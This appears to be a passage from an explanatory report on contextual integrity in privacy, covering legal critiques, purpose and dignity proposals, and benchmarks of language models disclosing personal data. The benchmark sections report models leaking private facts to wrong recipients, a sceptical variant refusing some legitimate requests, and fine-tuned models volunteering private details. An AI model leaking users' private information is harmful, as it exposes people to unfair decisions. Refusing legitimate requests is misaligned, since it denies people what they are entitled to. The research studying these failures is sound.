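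Another objection is that contexts overlap and people disagree about where they end. A company can exploit this by designing its product so that customers come to expect a questionable flow of information. At the same symposium, Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University called this "context gaming". He proposed combining contextual integrity with data minimization, the rule that an organisation should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Companies can abuse that rule too, by stating a very broad purpose, but the two rules have different weaknesses.

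In the loan example, the bank could show trust scores in its app for years and then argue that customers expect them. Data minimization would still require the bank to explain why it needs a record of rude messages. If the bank answered that it was assessing "reliability" in general, an analyst could reply that borrowers do not expect a bank to do that. Where a boundary remains in dispute, it is safest to consider the purposes of both contexts, as with the bank and the marketplace.

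### Inferences and trained models

The theory works best when people understand what a piece of information means. A reading from a phone's motion sensor means little to most people, so they have no norm for it. Nissenbaum calls such signals data primitives and considers them a serious problem for her theory. In one of her examples, a machine-learning system uses phone sensor data to predict whether someone has an impulsive personality. In another, a manufacturer of lighting and heating controls insisted that privacy was irrelevant because its sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion. Those readings can reveal how many people are in a room and, combined with other records, who they are.

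She replies that the norms for an inference can justify limits on the raw data used to make it. She compares this to ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used to make bombs. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring people who bought more than a set amount to register, although the fertiliser is harmless when used on crops.

Applying this to every fact that might predict something would stop much useful work. Nissenbaum mentions a reported link between buying premium birdseed and being creditworthy. Restricting the step at which a lender turns purchases into a credit judgment makes more sense than regulating birdseed. Nissenbaum suggests that companies should disclose such steps, answer for the results and bear the burden of showing that the steps cause no harm. She says she has no detailed recommendations.

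People seem to judge some inferences differently from others. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people on information AI systems had generated about a person. Participants found it more appropriate for others to receive information about the person's present or near future than predictions about the distant future. A lender allowed to estimate someone's current income could therefore still breach a norm by predicting their earnings 20 years from now.

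Contextual integrity is harder to apply to a trained model than to a score that a bank buys, where an analyst can name the sender and the recipient. A model trained on millions of past decisions is influenced by them when it judges an applicant, even though no identifiable message about that applicant has passed from one office to another.

### Whether courts should use the theory

Some legal critics argue that the theory's popularity among scholars is dangerous, because the theory would weaken privacy if courts adopted it. They imagine a neutral judge hearing disputes between companies and the people whose data they hold. The judge would have to weigh efficiency, security, freedom and many other values without any ranking among them, and also decide what context the parties are in. A search engine might resemble a library, where readers expect confidentiality, or a shop, where they expect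 less. Even the library comparison could count against privacy, because libraries often ask people to prove who they are before borrowing a book.

The critics expect companies to win most of these arguments in the long run, since they can pay for better lawyers and experts. A company that loses can change its practice slightly and try again. If the company wins, the practice spreads, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm in the next case. Mistakes that harm privacy would therefore last longer than mistakes that protect it. Past rulings would help little in later cases, because each would concern a particular context.

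This is a prediction, not a finding from decided cases, and the critics do not claim that another theory would do better. Consent is easier for a judge to check, but GM's Smart Driver enrolment screens show how little a customer's agreement can mean. Still, the critics make a good case against using the full procedure as a legal test in every dispute. An individual plaintiff can rarely afford to collect the evidence it requires about default rates, customer behaviour and the purposes of institutions.

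The critics suggest three repairs, which are giving priority to one party's view of the context, ranking the values, and banning some practices outright, even if people get used to them. They doubt that the result would still be contextual integrity, but that matters less to a legislator than whether the rule works. EU consumer credit law already includes a flat ban alongside its general test of relevance. A designer can use the full procedure to find problems early, while courts enforce simpler rules based on that procedure.

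### Purpose and dignity

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, propose a fixed minimum of this kind. They base it on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. Under their proposal, a practice that pushes anyone below the minimum for any capability is wrong, even if it follows every local norm.

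They would also add purpose as a sixth parameter. In their example, a company uses an AI assistant to summarise meetings and draft emails, and later uses the same stored data to estimate how productive its employees are. The five original parameters can look the same even though the practice has changed completely. The bank in the loan example could do something similar by using the score to decide which late borrowers to pursue first. Nissenbaum had already written that she was "increasingly persuaded" of the need for a parameter covering use, partly because one company can obtain another's data by buying that company.

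The case for adding purpose is strong, since several of the worst surprises for travellers and benefit claimants came from a new use of data that an agency already held or could lawfully obtain. The dignity minimum is harder to apply. Roemmich and colleagues write that economic harm violates it when the harm foreseeably shuts someone out of work, property, education or basic material security. One refused loan rarely does that, but refusals from every lender might, and a single bank usually cannot tell which an applicant faces. Roemmich and colleagues support their proposal with examples rather than a trial in a working system.

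### Language models in conversation

A bank might use a language model to read applications or write to other companies. The model could then hold information from several contexts at once, so it matters whether it can keep each piece in its proper context. The main experiments on this question test what models disclose in messages, not how they decide on loans or jobs.

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had language models play two characters who exchanged text messages. One character held a Social Security number (or a foreign equivalent), a bank account number or a home address, and the other tried to get it. The 36 scenarios fell into four types, which the researchers illustrate with a shopper's home address:

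- No need: another shopper asks for the address while they are comparing laptops.
- Role elsewhere: the other shopper works for a courier firm, but nobody is arranging a delivery.
- Wrong recipient: the shopper has bought something and a delivery team needs the address, but someone in marketing asks for it.
- Right recipient: the delivery team asks.

Sharing was appropriate only in the last type. Each set-up ran every scenario three times, which gave 27 conversations per type and 756 in all. The table shows how often the character with the information acted appropriately.

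| Model and set-up | No need | Role elsewhere | Wrong recipient | Right recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 93% | 41% | 100% |
| Same, weighing consequences | 85% | 44% | 37% | 100% |
| Same, with a trusting character | 48% | 11% | 37% | 100% |
| Same, with a sceptical character | 100% | 89% | 56% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81% | 78% | 56% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 78% | 52% | 100% |
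| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 78% | 33% | 100% |

The models did badly when the information was needed but the wrong person asked for it. In one scenario, a college billing office needed a student's bank details to send a refund, but the student gave them to a classmate. An AI agent handling loan files could make a similar mistake by sending the wrong department a document that the bank needed. The type of information also mattered. In the first set-up, the characters gave the wrong recipient a home address in eight of nine conversations, but a Social Security number in only two.

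Making the character sceptical reduced these leaks but also led it to refuse five of 27 legitimate requests. The abstract of *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports a trade-off between protection and usefulness in every variant. But the figures clearly show one only for the sceptical character, because every other variant always shared the information with the right recipient.

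These results are rough. The 41% could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 59%, and even that range is calculated as if repeated runs of one scenario were independent. The models were also playing people with particular personalities rather than following a bank's instructions, and all of them were older than the best models of late 2026.

### Assistants with long memories

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested models with access to facts from a user's earlier conversations. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and asked the models to write messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to a hospital. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It did this from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy, and the researchers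 kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

Leakage was the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should not have, across all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness was the share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Leakage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

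In a message to a bank's loan officer, the model wrote that the applicant's weight had fallen from 102 kg to 85 kg. In another message, to a landlord, it wrote that a prospective tenant had lost a nursing licence.

GPT-5's leakage rate is cumulative, so the 25.1% figure does not mean that a quarter of its messages contained something inappropriate. The rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% only with five attempts at each task. Small risks add up quickly over many messages. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in any one message has a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 independent messages.

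Stricter instructions to GPT-5 reduced leakage, but the model also left out more of what the recipient needed. It often selected the right subject but not the right details. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of those it should have withheld. A rule that allowed "financial data" would not have prevented those leaks.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark from CIMemories for its experiments because many of the CIMemories facts make sense only when read together, and many of the published labels are blank. Some blanks are probably deliberate, since only about 90 of the 147 facts had an agreed label for a typical task. The labels also represent GPT-5's estimate of what people find acceptable, and GPT-5 was one of the models tested. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025),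 in *Position*, argue more generally that research on language models applies contextual integrity inadequately. CIMemories, for example, covers only the comparison with norms and does not test whether a model can recognise that a norm is unfair or defeats the purpose of the context.

### Teaching models to reason about norms

Training seems to work better than instructions alone. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first prompted models to reason about which disclosures suited a task, then strengthened that reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They needed only about 700 artificial examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). The trained models made many fewer inappropriate disclosures without doing worse at their tasks, and the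 improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-labelled test.

The gain was smaller when a model had to handle a growing memory. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model leaked about 26% of the facts in CIMemories after 48 tasks. Leakage was about 21% with the method of Lan and colleagues and stayed below 5% with the paper's own method, SELFCI. These figures measure only leakage, not how many necessary facts the model still included. The untrained model's 26% is far below the 69% that Mireshghallah and colleagues found for a larger Qwen model, so the two teams probably ran the test differently.

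Later training can undo this kind of progress. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may begin to volunteer private details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A bank would therefore need to retest its assistant after every update.

### Five limits on decision systems

The theory and the cases suggest five limits that organisations could build into their systems. They block different routes, and none blocks them all.

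| Limit | Route it restricts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose tags | Lookups and inputs | Defining purposes and handling exceptions |
| Provenance and expiry dates | Lookups, inputs and borrowed labels | Record-keeping, and losing old data that are still useful |
| Corrections sent to every recipient | Copies of lookups and inputs | Logging every transfer and reopening decisions |
| Refusal of unrelated scores | Inputs | Less accurate decisions, sometimes at one group's expense |
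| Measurement of overlap | Shared models and shared training | Getting results from several deciders |

A purpose tag is a label on a record that lists the record's permitted uses. If the marketplace's payment records carried the tag "new loan decisions", the bank's software would not send them to the debt collection team. The wording has to be narrow, because a tag as broad as the purposes in the agreement between TSA and ICE would block very few uses. Roemmich and colleagues recommend building limits on use into access controls and into the records that track where data go, but they do not test this.

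The closest technical work concerns the memory of AI agents. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking who the audience is before a stored memory reaches the model. This is safer than relying on the model to withhold it, because a model cannot reveal something it never received. Clear labels should also help when the model has to decide what to share. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) found that models' mistakes about sharing often came from filling in missing information about the situation with assumptions.

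Provenance is a record of where a judgment came from and which earlier judgments it relied on. It would let a shop see that two fraud warnings came from the same mistaken block, and let a developer find every training label that came from a decision someone later reversed. An expiry date stops a system from using a judgment after a set time. Most negative entries on US credit reports already expire, though it is unclear how much this helps people find work.

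Expiry is harder in an AI agent that keeps its own notes. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may have copied a deleted record into summaries, caches or embeddings (numerical representations of text). The paper introduces a measure of how much each kind of storage still leaks after a deletion, and uses it to compare several deletion methods.

To send corrections, an organisation needs a list of everyone who received the judgment. Suppose the marketplace sells a wrong score to five banks and each bank passes it to four insurers. If the marketplace notifies only the banks, 20 of the 25 copies stay wrong, so each recipient must have a duty to pass the correction on. Each recipient must also have a duty to act on the correction, which the FTC's order did not impose on the buyers of GM's driving data. US law already requires credit bureaus to notify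 an employer of some corrections, which suggests that the cost is manageable. The cases do not show how often recipients change their decisions after receiving a correction.

The fourth limit is a list of permitted inputs. The bank would reject any score not on the list, including scores that mix relevant behaviour, such as late payments, with rude messages. This limit has the most evidence from real use, which comes from California's rule on driving data and the state bans on employer credit checks. Those bans probably hurt Black job-seekers, so before the bank removes an input, it should find out what its staff or model would use instead.

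None of these four limits helps when several decision-makers reach the same judgment because they use the same model or similar training data. An auditor could detect this by giving the same fictional applicants to each system and measuring outcome homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar with real applicants and the pymetrics models, but using fictional ones would avoid creating a new flow of personal information between competitors. The auditor would still have to find out whether any overlap came from a shared error, and the audit wouldn't protect anyone until someone changed a model or added another way to apply.

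### Judgments that remain after filtering

Removing an input does not remove a judgment that a model has already learned. Suppose the bank's staff used trust scores for years, approving 90% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low ones. The bank then deletes the scores and trains a model to imitate the staff's past decisions, using postcodes among other data. In one district 80% of applicants had high scores, compared with 40% in another. If only the postcodes help predict the decisions, the model will estimate the chance of approval at 78% in the first district and 54% in the second.

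A woman in the second district who had a high score used to have a 90% chance of a loan. The model now gives her a 54% chance because of her neighbours' scores, although the bank no longer holds any scores. A purpose tag would not detect this, since the model never receives a score.

The bank could train a new model on whether borrowers repaid, instead of on what its staff decided. But it has repayment records only for people who got loans, so it would know little about people refused because of their trust score. To learn more, it could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the earlier example, the bank still refused 400 applicants without a credit history. Lending to 100 of them would cost it about $46,000 on average, and about 82 of the 100 would repay.
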